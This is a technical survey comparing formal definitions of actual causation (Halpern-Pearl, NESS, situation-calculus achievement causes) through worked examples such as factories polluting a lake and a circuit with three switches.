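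In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition. Intuitively it isn't a cause, because nobody would have poisoned him without it.

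*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) deals with such cases by combining the definition with a theory of what normally happens. Halpern later developed a version with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in which a contingency counts only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts the story, so that contingency doesn't count.

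The contingency for the staggered launch contradicts its story in the same way. The contingency for the rocks may still count as normal, because children often miss bottles. It is harder to see how a lake could normally stay clean after absorbing enough waste to pollute it. Under the original definition, we can identify the speaker launch as a cause without this contingency, by supposing instead that the medicine factory stayed shut, which is possible. But we still need the impossible lake to show that the medicine launch wasn't a cause.

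Another complaint is that structural models can't express enough. Sarmiento and colleagues quote Hopkins and Pearl, who wrote in 2007 that this limit makes the models less than ideal for questions of actual causation, which need a language suited to complex, changing situations. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, add that the models lack quantifiers ("some lake", "every village") and don't distinguish actions from their effects. In the equations above, a launch and a polluted lake are both just variables, and only our labels show that an agent chose the launch.

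Halpern and Rafael Pass have answered that the definition doesn't depend on structural equations. In a passage that Liu and Belle quote, they argue that it can be used in any framework with a satisfactory account of counterfactuals. Liu and Belle do this for the situation calculus, a logic of actions and change. Their test removes a run of actions from the start of the history and skips any later actions that this makes impossible, so it never contradicts the action model. But it also doesn't hold facts fixed, so in the staggered case it has the same problem as the but-for test.

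### Sufficient sets instead of contingencies

The philosopher Sander Beckers keeps the structural equations and gives up the contingencies. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, reads each equation as a combination of causal laws in Wright's sense and builds the NESS test out of them:

- A set of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever the other endogenous variables are.
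- C = c directly causes E = e if it belongs to a set of actual values that is sufficient for E = e and would not be sufficient without it.
- C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct causes leads from one to the other.

In the staggered launch, the chain from the speaker launch to the outage runs through the speaker waste, the crossing at step 1, the polluted lake and the water-plant fault. The chain from the medicine launch stops at the medicine waste. CM₃ is false because the lake was already polluted, and the medicine waste did not contribute to that earlier pollution. In the joint launch, both chains reach the outage, so each launch is a cause by itself.

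This test alone counts too many things as causes. Suppose that only the medicine factory launches. The lake stays clean because the speaker factory doesn't launch, and a clean lake is necessary for the medicine waste to cross the threshold, so *not* launching the speakers counts as a cause of the outage. Beckers considers the equivalent result for Suzy's not throwing unacceptable. He therefore adds the counterfactual condition that some alternative to C = c would not have been a NESS cause of the same effect along the same path or a part of it.

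The actual speaker launch meets this condition, because if the speaker factory had stayed shut, its inactivity would have led to the outage only through the medicine crossing, which isn't on the actual path. When only the medicine factory runs, the speaker factory's inactivity fails the condition, because launching the speakers would have led to the outage by part of the same route.

To apply this condition, we change only the launch and let the equations determine everything that follows, so we don't have to suppose a lake that absorbs waste without becoming polluted. This is an advantage over Halpern's definition. But Beckers's definition depends just as much on the choice of variables. If we use the single discharge variable, a chain runs from the medicine launch through the discharge at step 3 to the missing water at step 5, and the medicine launch becomes a cause.

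Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, criticises the usual way of choosing between definitions, which is to find examples that an existing definition gets wrong and construct a new one that gets them right. He thinks there are too many examples and conflicting intuitions for this method to settle anything. Halpern himself says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one. Beckers instead starts from the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set, and combines six notions of causal sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions.

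One of the twelve definitions is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, and Beckers considers this equivalence a better argument for the modified definition than its record on examples. The two earlier versions don't fit the idea, because the conditions they treat as sufficient need not have occurred. Beckers prefers another of the twelve. Roughly, X = x and other conditions must together be sufficient for the effect along some network of variables, and some alternative to x must not be sufficient along any part of that network. He still argues for this definition partly from examples, but mostly uses Halpern and Pearl's own examples and intuitions.

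### What it costs to compute

Under the modified definition, we can prove that a launch was a cause by naming the variables to hold fixed and the alternative value, and we can check the proof by running the equations once. The problem therefore belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Halpern proves that it is NP-complete for single events. For sets of events, AC3 also requires us to rule out every smaller cause, which is a co-NP problem like checking the do-no-harm rule. The combined problem is complete for the class D₁ᵖ.

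In the hardness proof, choosing which facts to hold fixed amounts to choosing truth values for the variables of a formula. For any logical formula ψ over the variables X₁ to Xₙ, we can build a model in which each of these variables copies X₀, Y is true exactly when X₀ and ψ are both true, and every variable is actually false. Setting X₀ to "true" makes all the copies true, except those we hold at "false". So the falsity of X₀ caused the falsity of Y exactly when some combination of truth values satisfies ψ, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

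The original definition is harder because naming a contingency isn't enough to prove the claim. AC2(b) must also hold for every subset of the remaining variables, which adds a second exponential search inside the first. Halpern reports that Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed the problem to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes, and that Aleksandrowicz and colleagues showed the updated version to be D₂ᵖ-complete.

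Time indices make the search larger. Over five steps, the seven fluents and five events of the factory model become 67 variables, including the crossing variables. Excluding the speaker launch and the outage at step 5 leaves 65 variables, each of which we can hold fixed or leave free, so there are 2⁶⁵ combinations.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace this search with sampling. Their method, probabilistic causal impact, randomly draws sets of variables to hold fixed, along with alternative values for the candidate cause. For each draw, it tests whether the outcome would have persisted with the candidate unchanged and whether the outcome would have changed under the alternative value. Averaging the results gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score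 is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the actual-causality verdicts in all ten checks. The method also worked on models too large for exact enumeration to finish within 60 minutes.

The method requires a causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, which a planner's action model provides once we translate it into equations. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reduce the computation needed in the worst case and that sampling can miss a rare set of facts that reveals a cause. In the staggered launch, if we decide by coin toss whether to hold each of the 65 variables fixed, only one draw in 4,096 makes the outage at step 5 depend on the speaker launch. The draw must include CM₃ and leave out ten variables on the speaker side, such as the polluted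 lake at step 2, that would bring the outage back. Smaller sets work much better. If we hold one randomly chosen variable fixed, the chance of picking CM₃ is one in 65. In their benchmark, Urbaniak and colleagues likewise found that restricting the search to small sets reduced accuracy only slightly.

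## Finding the actions that were needed in a sufficient set

Wright's NESS test starts from the conditions that actually held, whereas the but-for test and the Halpern-Pearl definition both depend on what would have happened if an agent had not acted. As stated in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the test is that A caused B if some set S of events that all occurred is sufficient for B, but S without A is not. The paper traces the test to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and credits Wright with working it out in detail.

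The test only requires a cause to be necessary for its set to be sufficient, so an action can be a cause even if the harm would have happened without it. In the joint launch, the speaker launch was enough to pollute the lake, and so was the medicine launch together with the broken treatment plant. Neither set is sufficient without its launch, so both launches are causes, even though stopping just one of them would not have saved the village's water.

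The test also covers harms that no single act could have produced. In an example from Wright's 1985 article, as described in reading notes at adambrown.info, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are needed to cause the injury. No unit was necessary for the injury or sufficient by itself, but each belongs to a set of five that would have fallen short without it, so all seven releases are causes.

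### What "sufficient" has to mean

Halpern objected in 2008 that the test lacks a clear definition of sufficiency. One of Wright's own examples shows why it needs one. Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. If "sufficient" only means that the conditions guarantee the outcome, Paula's poisoning passes the test, because the poison guaranteed Victoria's death. The staggered launch has the same structure, because the medicine launch and the broken treatment plant guarantee that the village has no water at step 5, whatever the speaker factory does.

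Wright answers that the sufficiency must be causal. In a 2011 passage that Sarmiento and colleagues quote, he defines causal sufficiency as the presence of all the conditions in the antecedent of the relevant causal law. A law about poisoning would presumably require the victim to be alive when the poison takes effect, but Victoria had already died. Similarly, waste can push a lake over a threshold only if the lake is still below it.

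Fumerton and Kress wrote in 2001 that none of Wright's critics had undermined the central thrust of his theory, but they devoted their own article to preemption and to the difference between lawful and causal sufficiency. The idea can also be formalised in more than one way. Beckers lists the questions that anyone formalising it must answer, such as whether a condition is necessary because the set is no longer sufficient when we remove it, or when we give it a different value. Of his twelve candidate definitions, several are equivalent and one is impossible to satisfy, which leaves six.

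### Direct causes

Sarmiento and colleagues formalise the test for planners, whose action models already express causal laws as triggers and effects. They start from the deterministic part of PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, then add exogenous events and allow events to happen at the same time. Their definitions rely on actual effects, which exclude anything that was already true.

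Let ψ be a condition that is true at step t. It can be a single literal (a fluent or its negation) or several literals joined by "and" and "or". A *backing* for ψ is a set W of literals that is enough to make ψ true, where no smaller part of W is enough. For example, the discharge into the lake has the trigger SW ∨ (MW ∧ TB), where SW is speaker waste, MW is medicine waste and TB means that the treatment plant is broken. This trigger has two backings, {SW} and {MW, TB}.

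The next task is to find the events that put the backing in place. Different parts of it may have become true at different times, so we divide W into parts W₁, …, Wₖ and match each part Wᵢ with an earlier step tᵢ. Write S(tᵢ) for the state at that step, and S(tᵢ) ▷ C for the state that follows if only the events in C happen. A set of event occurrences is a sufficient set of direct NESS-causes of ψ if it consists of groups C₁, …, Cₖ, one for each step, such that:

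- S(tᵢ) ▷ Cᵢ ⊨ Wᵢ, so the events in Cᵢ put their part of the backing in place.
- S(tᵢ) ▷ C′ ⊭ Wᵢ for every smaller part C′ of Cᵢ, so each event in the group was needed.
- Wᵢ holds at every step from tᵢ + 1 to t, so nothing undid their work in the meantime.

An event is a direct NESS-cause if it belongs to at least one such set.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that a simple search finds the actions that were needed in a sufficient set. For a single literal, we go back to the last time it became true and take every event at that step that had it as an effect. For an "and", we do this for each literal. For an "or", we do it only for the alternatives that are true at step t. If two events make the same literal true at the same moment, each forms a sufficient set by itself, so both are causes.

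Because literals can be negative, the search also finds what Wright calls negative causes, where the absence of something was needed for the outcome. For example, if the model had a fluent for "treatment plant working" and the trigger required it to be false, an operator who switched the plant off during the trace would be among the causes.

### From exogenous events to decisions

The direct cause of the outage is the water-plant fault. To trace the fault back to an action, we replace each exogenous event with the causes of its trigger at the step when it happened, and repeat until we reach an action or the start of the record. All the events we find this way are NESS-causes of the harm.

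The search stops at actions because the model doesn't derive an agent's decision from anything else. The search traces what Berreby and colleagues call strong relations. If a set of causes contains only actions, Sarmiento and colleagues call it a set of decisional causes. A set that includes a placeholder event, which they date to step −1, isn't decisional.

Here is the search for the causes of "the village has no water" at step 3.

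| What we look for | Joint launch | Staggered launch |
|---|---|---|
| Event that made "no water" true | water-plant fault, step 2 | water-plant fault, step 2 |
| Event that made its trigger, "lake polluted", true | discharge, step 1 | discharge, step 1 |
| Backings of the discharge that held at step 1 | {SW} and {MW, TB} | {SW} |
| Events that put those backings in place | launch speakers, step 0; launch medicines, step 0; placeholder for TB, step −1 | launch speakers, step 0 |

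Keeping only the actions in the last row gives the answers that Sarmiento and colleagues expected. The joint launch also yields the broken treatment plant, because the medicine waste could reach the lake untreated only if the plant was broken. The staggered launch doesn't, because the speaker waste never passes through the plant.

The medicine launch does cause something in the staggered case. Its waste exists from step 3 and, because the treatment plant is still broken, provides a second backing for that step's discharge. But the lake is already polluted, so this discharge has no actual effect and the causal chain ends there. For the same reason, the repeated discharges missing from the printed trace of the joint launch do not change the causes.

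The NESS test gives the same verdict on the staggered launch whenever we ask. The but-for test no longer counted the speaker launch as a cause at step 5, but the NESS search still goes back to when the outage began and finds the same chain. We also don't need the crossing variables that the Halpern-Pearl definition required. A single discharge event is enough because the actual effects already show which discharge changed the lake. Splitting the discharge into one event per factory gives the same answers in both versions of the example.

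For the joint launch, Sarmiento and colleagues mistakenly print the two launches and the broken treatment plant as one sufficient set. Under their own definition, each backing has its own set, so the speaker launch forms one alone, and the medicine launch and the broken plant form another. Separating the sets doesn't change which events are causes, but it shows that either factory could have caused the outage by itself. If both kinds of waste had been needed to cause the outage, there would be one backing, {SW, MW}, and one set containing both launches. The correction also makes the speaker launch a decisional set by itself, whereas the paper describes the three-member set as the closest available.

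### The test as a logic program

To compute causes automatically, Sarmiento and colleagues translate their definitions into answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are collections of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain only statements the rules support. In a rule, "not" before a statement means that the solver cannot derive that statement.

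The program has four parts. One describes the fluents, the events and the initial state, and another lists the agents' actions and when they happen. A third part computes the trace, and a fourth finds the causes. Only the description and the list of actions change from one problem to the next. In words, the main rules for finding causes are:

1. An event that makes a literal true is a direct cause of it at the next step.
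2. If the literal stays true, the event remains a direct cause of it.
3. A direct cause of a literal is also a direct cause of any true "and" that contains the literal, and a direct cause of a true alternative is a direct cause of the whole "or".
4. A cause of an exogenous event's trigger is also a cause of everything that the event causes.

The second rule applies only to literals. Sarmiento and colleagues concluded from an example of a circuit with parallel switches that extending the rule to compound conditions would keep causes that no longer play any part.

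The program is provably sound and complete, meaning that every cause it derives is a cause under the formal definition and that it derives all such causes. Separate theorems cover direct causes, causes found through a chain, and causes of exogenous events. The soundness proof for single literals uses induction on how long the literal has been true. For chains, the induction is on the time between cause and effect.

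The theorems apply only if each trigger is an "or" of "and"s in which no alternative implies another. Suppose the speaker waste alone is enough for a discharge, but someone writes the trigger as SW ∨ (SW ∧ MW). The second alternative is redundant, and the definition excludes it because {SW, MW} contains more than is necessary. But the program doesn't check for redundancy, so in a joint launch it would wrongly list the medicine launch as a cause.

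Unlike the definition, the program also doesn't record which causes belong together in a sufficient set. It derives only pairs of a cause and an effect, so its output for the joint launch has the same form whether either launch alone would have been enough or both were necessary. Someone who needed to know which, perhaps to divide liability, would have to find the sets separately.

The theorems prove that the program matches the definition, but they can't show that the definition captures Wright's test or agrees with what courts or ordinary people would call a cause. For that, the paper relies on the two factory examples and the circuit. It reports no experiments on larger problems and no running times.

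The method will probably be fast, at least once we have the trace, because it needs to trace each event occurrence back only once. The do-no-harm rule may have to try every subset of a plan, and the Halpern-Pearl definition may have to try every set of facts to hold fixed. The triggers could be a problem, though, because some conditions need many alternatives when written as an "or" of "and"s. For Wright's seven polluters, the condition "at least five of the seven" needs 21. "At least ten of twenty" needs 184,756.

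The appendix's input for the staggered launch reverses the order in the text, starting the medicine factory at step 0 and the speaker factory at step 1. With this input, the published code would list the medicine launch and the broken treatment plant as causes, but not the speaker launch.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition assumes a deterministic world. If untreated waste polluted the lake only nine times out of ten, no launch would be sufficient for pollution, even when pollution followed. A modeller might add a fluent for the hidden condition that made the difference, such as the water level, but the record would then have to include that condition.

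Time also moves in discrete steps, so the order of events within a step is lost. In the original story, the medicine factory starts a few hours after the speaker factory. With one-hour steps, the speaker waste preempts the medicine waste. With one-day steps, both launches can fall within the same step, so the definition treats them as a joint launch and counts both as causes.

Sarmiento and colleagues leave out what agents know or believe. The agent at the medicine factory might have had no way of knowing that the treatment plant was broken, but the definition would give the same result if it had known. This is reasonable for causal responsibility, but we would need much more to assign blame.

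The NESS definition also has a less obvious gap in how it handles facts that stay true. In the bodyguard example, the assassin poisoned the coffee only because of the bodyguard's antidote, yet the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival. Under the NESS definition, the only cause is the placeholder for his being alive at the start, since nothing made him alive during the trace. This seems a better answer. But the definition would give the same answer if the assassin had been going to poison him anyway, and in that case the bodyguard did save his life. Sarmiento and colleagues intend to add a relation of prevention in future work.

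### Whether causal inquiry can be free of values

Sarmiento and colleagues describe their definition as factual and independent of policy choices, which is what Wright requires of the causal part of a legal inquiry. The definition is largely factual, because we search through events that happened and never have to suppose a lake that absorbs waste without becoming polluted. Working out what state a smaller group of events would have produced is slightly hypothetical, but we can read the answer off the listed effects.

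The definition's independence from policy is harder to assess. It doesn't use utilities, permits or the value of medicines, so none of them can change whether the launches count as causes. Some accounts of causation, however, depend on what is normal. Halpern draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people imagining a different outcome tend to change what was exceptional and leave what was routine. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, we blame the traffic, although leaving earlier would also have helped.

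This suggests that, in the joint launch, people who regard the speaker factory's permitted discharge as routine would be more likely to name the medicine launch as the cause. "Normal" can mean what usually happens or what is supposed to happen. If it includes what is supposed to happen, causal judgements are partly value judgements.

A defender of the NESS test can reply that both launches were causes, and that normality affects which one people single out. This reply treats the selection of a cause as a separate question, probably one of policy. Hart and Honoré were less willing to leave it to policy. According to Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, they claimed that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact, based on a distinction we draw in ordinary life. The NESS test doesn't draw this line, so in the joint launch the broken treatment plant has the same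 status as the decision to start production.

The more serious difficulty is that someone has to write the model. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl say that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) adds that a story often doesn't determine which variables to use. These remarks are about structural equations, but whoever writes a planner's action model has similar freedom.

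Suppose the medicine factory's engineers rewrite the trigger for the discharge as SW ∨ (MW ∧ TB ∧ ¬SW). The new trigger is logically equivalent to the original, so every plan produces the same trace. The new trigger also meets the theorems' conditions. But in the joint launch there is speaker waste at step 1, which makes the second alternative false. The only remaining backing is {SW}, so the medicine launch is no longer a cause.

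Priorities between events can also remove the medicine launch from the causes. If the model has a separate discharge event for each factory and gives the speaker discharge priority, the speaker discharge blocks the medicine discharge whenever both are due. These two events don't have contradictory effects. Sarmiento and colleagues intend priorities for events that do, but neither their rules for a valid trace nor their program enforces this.

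The usual reply is that such choices are part of the model, not the test. Halpern takes this view of his own definition. He thinks disagreements about causes often come from disagreements about the causal model, and that a formal definition at least makes it easier to say where the models differ. Two people who accept the same action model and trace must accept the same NESS-causes, even if they disagree about connected speakers.

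This reply works well when the models differ on a fact about the world, such as how much waste the lake can take. It works less well for the rewritten trigger, because both versions predict the same outcome for any plan, so no observation of the lake could give us a reason to prefer one. Getting the model before any harm occurs, as planners normally do, doesn't help either, because a model with the rewritten trigger would pass every test of its predictions.

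We can easily close this gap by requiring each trigger to list every minimal combination of literals that is enough to make it true. Both versions then reduce to SW ∨ (MW ∧ TB), and the medicine launch is a cause again. We can also allow priorities only between events whose effects contradict each other. A program could check both requirements without knowing which factory anyone favoured. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock call for principles of this kind for reasonable models in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011). They add that far more work is needed before causal models are ready for applications.

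No such rule will choose the fluents or the length of a step, and norms do influence those choices. Wright and Puppe write that legal responsibility requires the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct to have caused the injury. If the speaker factory's permit covered half its waste, the wrongful aspect would be the other half. The model treats all the speaker waste as one true-or-false fluent, so it can't test whether the excess contributed to the outage until someone adds a fluent for it. The permit would then determine what we ask about, but the answer would still depend on how much waste the lake could take.

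## Tracing a harm back through a history of actions

The NESS search works backwards from a harm through the events that produced it. A similar search for the situation calculus, a logic from the 1960s, existed four years before Sarmiento and colleagues published theirs.

In this logic, a situation is a history of actions, not a state. The initial situation S₀ is the history in which nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) is the history s followed by the action a. Poss(a, s) means that a is possible at the end of s. Each fluent has an axiom that specifies exactly when it is true after an action. For example, the village has no water after action a if a is the water-plant fault, or if the village already had no water before a. These axioms let us turn a question about the situation after an action into an equivalent question about the situation before it, a step called regression. The logic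 also has quantifiers, so we can ask what caused "some village has no water" without saying which village.

All change in the situation calculus comes from named actions, and in the work on causes discussed here only one action happens at a time. To write the staggered launch in this form, we treat the discharge and the water-plant fault as actions too, and number everything from 0:

launch speakers (0), discharge (1), water-plant fault (2), launch medicines (3), discharge (4), water-plant fault (5)

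The last two actions change nothing, because by then the lake is polluted and the village has no water.

### The action that made the outcome true

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, were concerned that counterfactual definitions lack objective criteria for choosing which hypothetical worlds to consider. They proposed the *achievement cause*, which we can find from the history and the axioms alone. Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance restated the definition in 2021, partly to cover what agents know about causes. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, present the restated version, which has two clauses:

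- An action a is the *primary cause* of an outcome φ if φ was false just before a, became true with a, and stayed true until the end of the history.
- Anything that caused "a is possible, and φ holds after a" in the history before a is also a cause of φ.

The second clause covers earlier actions that made action *a* possible or gave it the effect it had. We apply both clauses again to each new condition until no earlier action made the condition true.

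In one of the paper's examples, a power plant's cooling system fails, a crew fixes it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order at the end. The repair is also a cause, because only a working system can fail, and so is the first failure, because a crew can only fix a system that has failed. The radiation measurements taken in between are not causes. The definition is only about causal responsibility, so it counts the repair as a cause even though few people would blame the crew.

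For the staggered launch, we start at the end of the history and look for the action that cut off the water.

| Outcome to explain | Primary cause | What that action depended on |
|---|---|---|
| The village has no water | water-plant fault (2) | lake polluted |
| The lake is polluted, before action 2 | discharge (1) | speaker waste, or medicine waste and treatment plant broken |
| One of those two conditions holds, before action 1 | launch speakers (0) | nothing |

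The speaker launch is the only launch among the causes, which is the expected answer. After finding the fault at 2, the search only looks further back, so it never reaches the medicine launch. The answer would be the same if the medicine launch came just before the fault, because the lake was already polluted by then.

The joint launch is harder, because we have to write one launch before the other. Whichever we write first, the speaker launch or the medicine launch, makes the discharge's condition true and becomes the cause, and the other adds nothing. Khan and colleagues prove that an outcome never has more than one primary cause, so we can't use this definition to credit both launches with making the same condition true.

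Oddly, it does find both launches if the damage requires both kinds of waste. The second launch is then the primary cause of the discharge's condition, and the first is a cause because the second would not have had that effect without it. Batusov and Soutchanski were aware of the general problem. In a passage that Sarmiento and colleagues quote, they write that a broader definition needs explicit time and concurrent actions, and that some popular examples from philosophy can't be modelled faithfully without them.

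### Removing a cause together with its backups

The achievement definition does not depend on what would have happened without the action. Khan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people do consider this when they think about causes, and they look for a counterfactual check that the causes under their definition pass.

Deleting the primary cause alone is not enough. Suppose a pipe ruptures, a crew fixes it, and the history then records two more ruptures in a row. The first of these two is the primary cause of the pipe's being ruptured at the end, but if we delete it, the last rupture has the same result. This is the usual problem of preemption, so their check also removes the backups:

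1. Replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing.
2. If the outcome still follows, find its primary cause in the changed history. This action is a preempted contributor, so replace it too.
3. Continue until the changed history has no primary cause.

Khan and colleagues call the result a defused situation. They prove that if nothing in place at the start could produce the outcome, then either the outcome no longer holds in the defused situation or the changed history can no longer be carried out. Their theorem concerns quantities that change continuously, but the same procedure works for the outage.

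| Actions replaced | Primary cause of the outage | No water at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| none | water-plant fault (2) | yes |
| fault (2) | water-plant fault (5) | yes |
| faults (2) and (5) | none | no |

The check succeeds here because, if the village has water at the start and none at the end, some action was the last to cut it off. Once no such action is left, the village must have water. The check therefore confirms that the outage depends on the primary cause and its backups taken together, but it doesn't justify calling one of them the cause and the others backups. Khan and colleagues say the check doesn't prove the definition correct, since a definition that always picked the last real action in the history would also pass.

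We also learn little about the launches from the check, because the primary cause of the outage is a fault in the water plant. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes for later work. We could instead apply the check to the discharge's condition, whose primary cause is the speaker launch. But if we replace the speaker launch, there is no waste for the discharge at 1, and the history becomes impossible. This counts as a pass under the theorem, and the procedure stops before it gets to the medicine launch. To go further, we would have to skip impossible actions, as Lindner and colleagues do when they shorten a plan.

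### Outcomes that build up gradually

The main purpose of the 2026 paper is to handle continuous change, where an action may bring about an outcome only after some time, with irrelevant actions in between. In its example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures after 5 seconds, the cooling system fails after 15, someone measures the radiation after 20, and a crew fixes the pipe after 26. The temperature rises by 35 degrees a second when only the pipe has ruptured and by 100 when the cooling system has failed as well.

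The core reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The most recent action is the radiation measurement, but it didn't affect the temperature. So Khan and colleagues find the stretch of the history in which the outcome came about and then lasted. They then identify the conditions that set the rate of change during that stretch, and call the action that brought about those conditions the primary cause. Here, that action is the failure of the cooling system. If we replace the failure with an action that does nothing, the core is only at 685 degrees when the crew fixes the pipe.

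When a quantity changes gradually, a preempted contributor can come before the primary cause. If the crew had arrived after 40 seconds, the ruptured pipe alone would have taken the core past 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds. The rupture would then be a preempted contributor, even though it happened 10 seconds before the primary cause. With all-or-nothing changes, an earlier action that was enough for the outcome would have been the cause itself.

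The definition gives a questionable answer for harms that accumulate. Suppose we replace "lake polluted" with a pollution level that rises when one factory discharges and rises faster when both do. The speaker factory runs for a week and brings the lake almost to the threshold. The medicine factory then starts, and the lake crosses the threshold a minute later. Under the definition, the medicine launch is the primary cause because it caused the faster rate, even though nearly all of the pollution came from the speaker factory. A definition that covered indirect causes could add the speaker launch, but it would still give the medicine launch more prominence.

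### Effects that depend on chance

The NESS definition doesn't cover a launch that pollutes the lake only nine times out of ten. In 2024, Maryam Rostamigiv and colleagues extended the achievement definition to such cases by separating what the agent does from how the environment reacts. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) develops the idea further. If the log records the reactions, the ordinary definition still works. If it records only the agent's actions, we have to consider every possible history of those actions and the environment's reactions in which the outcome occurs, since we know it did. An action *certainly causes* the outcome if it is a cause in all of these histories, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one.

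The paper's example is a robot that sends a message and then moves through two risky locations to a safe one. Entering a risky location may make it vulnerable to interference, and it ends up vulnerable. The move to the first risky location is certainly a cause, since it either made the robot vulnerable or allowed it to go on to the second. The move to the second is only possibly a cause, because the robot may already have been vulnerable by then. Sending the message and moving to the safe location are not possible causes.

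The 2024 method had to go through every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions. The 2025 paper extends regression to turn a question about a sequence of actions into an equivalent question about a sequence one action shorter.

Neither notion uses probabilities, which anyone acting on a finding about the cause would want to know. Suppose each factory's launch independently has a nine-in-ten chance of polluting a clean lake, the medicine factory starts after the speaker factory, and we later find the lake polluted. Both launches are possible causes and neither is a certain cause. But the speaker launch was the cause in ten out of eleven such cases, since the medicine launch could only be the cause if the speaker waste had failed to pollute the lake.

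### A purely counterfactual definition

Liu and Belle wanted a simpler definition that doesn't rely on recursion. Their cause is an opening stretch of the history, the shortest one that meets two conditions:

- The outcome holds at the end of the stretch and from then on.
- If we remove the stretch and skip any later actions that have become impossible, the outcome doesn't hold.

A history of *n* actions has only *n* opening stretches to try, so this is much cheaper to compute than the do-no-harm rule.

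Liu and Belle prove that their stretch always contains every achievement cause. The outcome must hold from the end of the stretch onwards, so the stretch has to reach at least as far as the primary cause, and all the other achievement causes come earlier. But the stretch may also contain much else. In the staggered launch, it can't end at the fault at 2, because the remaining actions would still cut off the water: the medicine factory launches, its waste reaches the lake and the plant fails. The stretch has to include the medicine launch, because without it the later discharge and fault are impossible, and so the medicine launch becomes part of the cause.

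The answer also depends on where the log ends. If it ended with the medicine launch, before the second discharge, removing the first three actions would be enough to save the water, so the medicine launch would not be part of the cause. The achievement definition gives the same answer for both logs.

Liu and Belle discuss the same difficulty for outcomes with an "or" in them. Suppose a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the outcome to explain is that it is holding C or D. The achievement cause is picking up C, which made the statement true. Liu and Belle's definition gives both actions together, because picking up D would have been enough if the robot had not picked up C. In *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?* (Liu and Belle 2025), a short version of their work, they acknowledge that some readers will find this counterintuitive and that counterfactual causes handle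 preemption badly. They point out that Halpern's modified definition also gives the pair if the model leaves out the order of events.

When the competing routes take several steps, the definition can include only some of the steps in one of them. Suppose the robot picks up C and drops it, which breaks it, and then picks up D, cools it until it is brittle and drops it too. The cause of "C or D is broken" consists of picking up C, dropping C and picking up D. Picking up D is included only because the robot can't cool or drop what it isn't holding, so removing that action prevents the rest of the second route. This makes sense as a list of what we would have to remove to prevent the outcome, but it seems wrong as an explanation of why something is broken, because C was already broken before the robot touched D.

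### Three switches and an electrocution

The achievement definition also has trouble with conditions that contain an "or". Sarmiento and colleagues show this with a circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments. A person is strapped to electrodes, which are connected to a voltage source through three parallel switches. Current flows if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. At the start, switch 1 is closed, switches 2 and 3 are open, and the source is off. At step 0, one agent opens switch 1 while another closes switch 2. At step 1, a third agent closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the source, and the person is electrocuted.

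Under the NESS definition, the causes are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source. At step 2, two combinations are each enough for the current to flow, and each of these three actions belongs to at least one of them.

To apply the achievement definition, we have to order the simultaneous actions. Turning on the source is the primary cause in any order, so we next ask what made it true that at least one switch was closed. The answer depends on which of the two actions at step 0 we put first.

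| Event | Achievement definition, switch 1 opened first | Achievement definition, switch 2 closed first | NESS definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 closed at the start | no | only if a placeholder represents it | no |
| Opening switch 1 | no | no | no |
| Closing switch 2 | cause | no | cause |
| Closing switch 3 | no | no | cause |
| Turning on the source | primary cause | primary cause | cause |

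If switch 1 opens first, all the switches are open for a moment, and closing switch 2 then makes it true that at least one is closed. If switch 2 closes first, at least one switch is closed throughout, so no action in the history made that true. The source is off at this stage, so the order doesn't affect the victim, but it determines whether the agent at switch 2 counts as having caused the electrocution.

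Sarmiento and colleagues object that Batusov and Soutchanski's definition would count the initial position of switch 1 as an achievement cause, even though switch 1 was open when the current flowed and played no part in the electrocution. Their reading corresponds to the third column, which adds a placeholder event for the initial position, as their own model does. Without the placeholder, the objection fails, because the definition as reviewed in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) allows only actions from the history as causes. But the result is hardly better, since turning on the source is then the only cause, and both switches that carried the current are left out.

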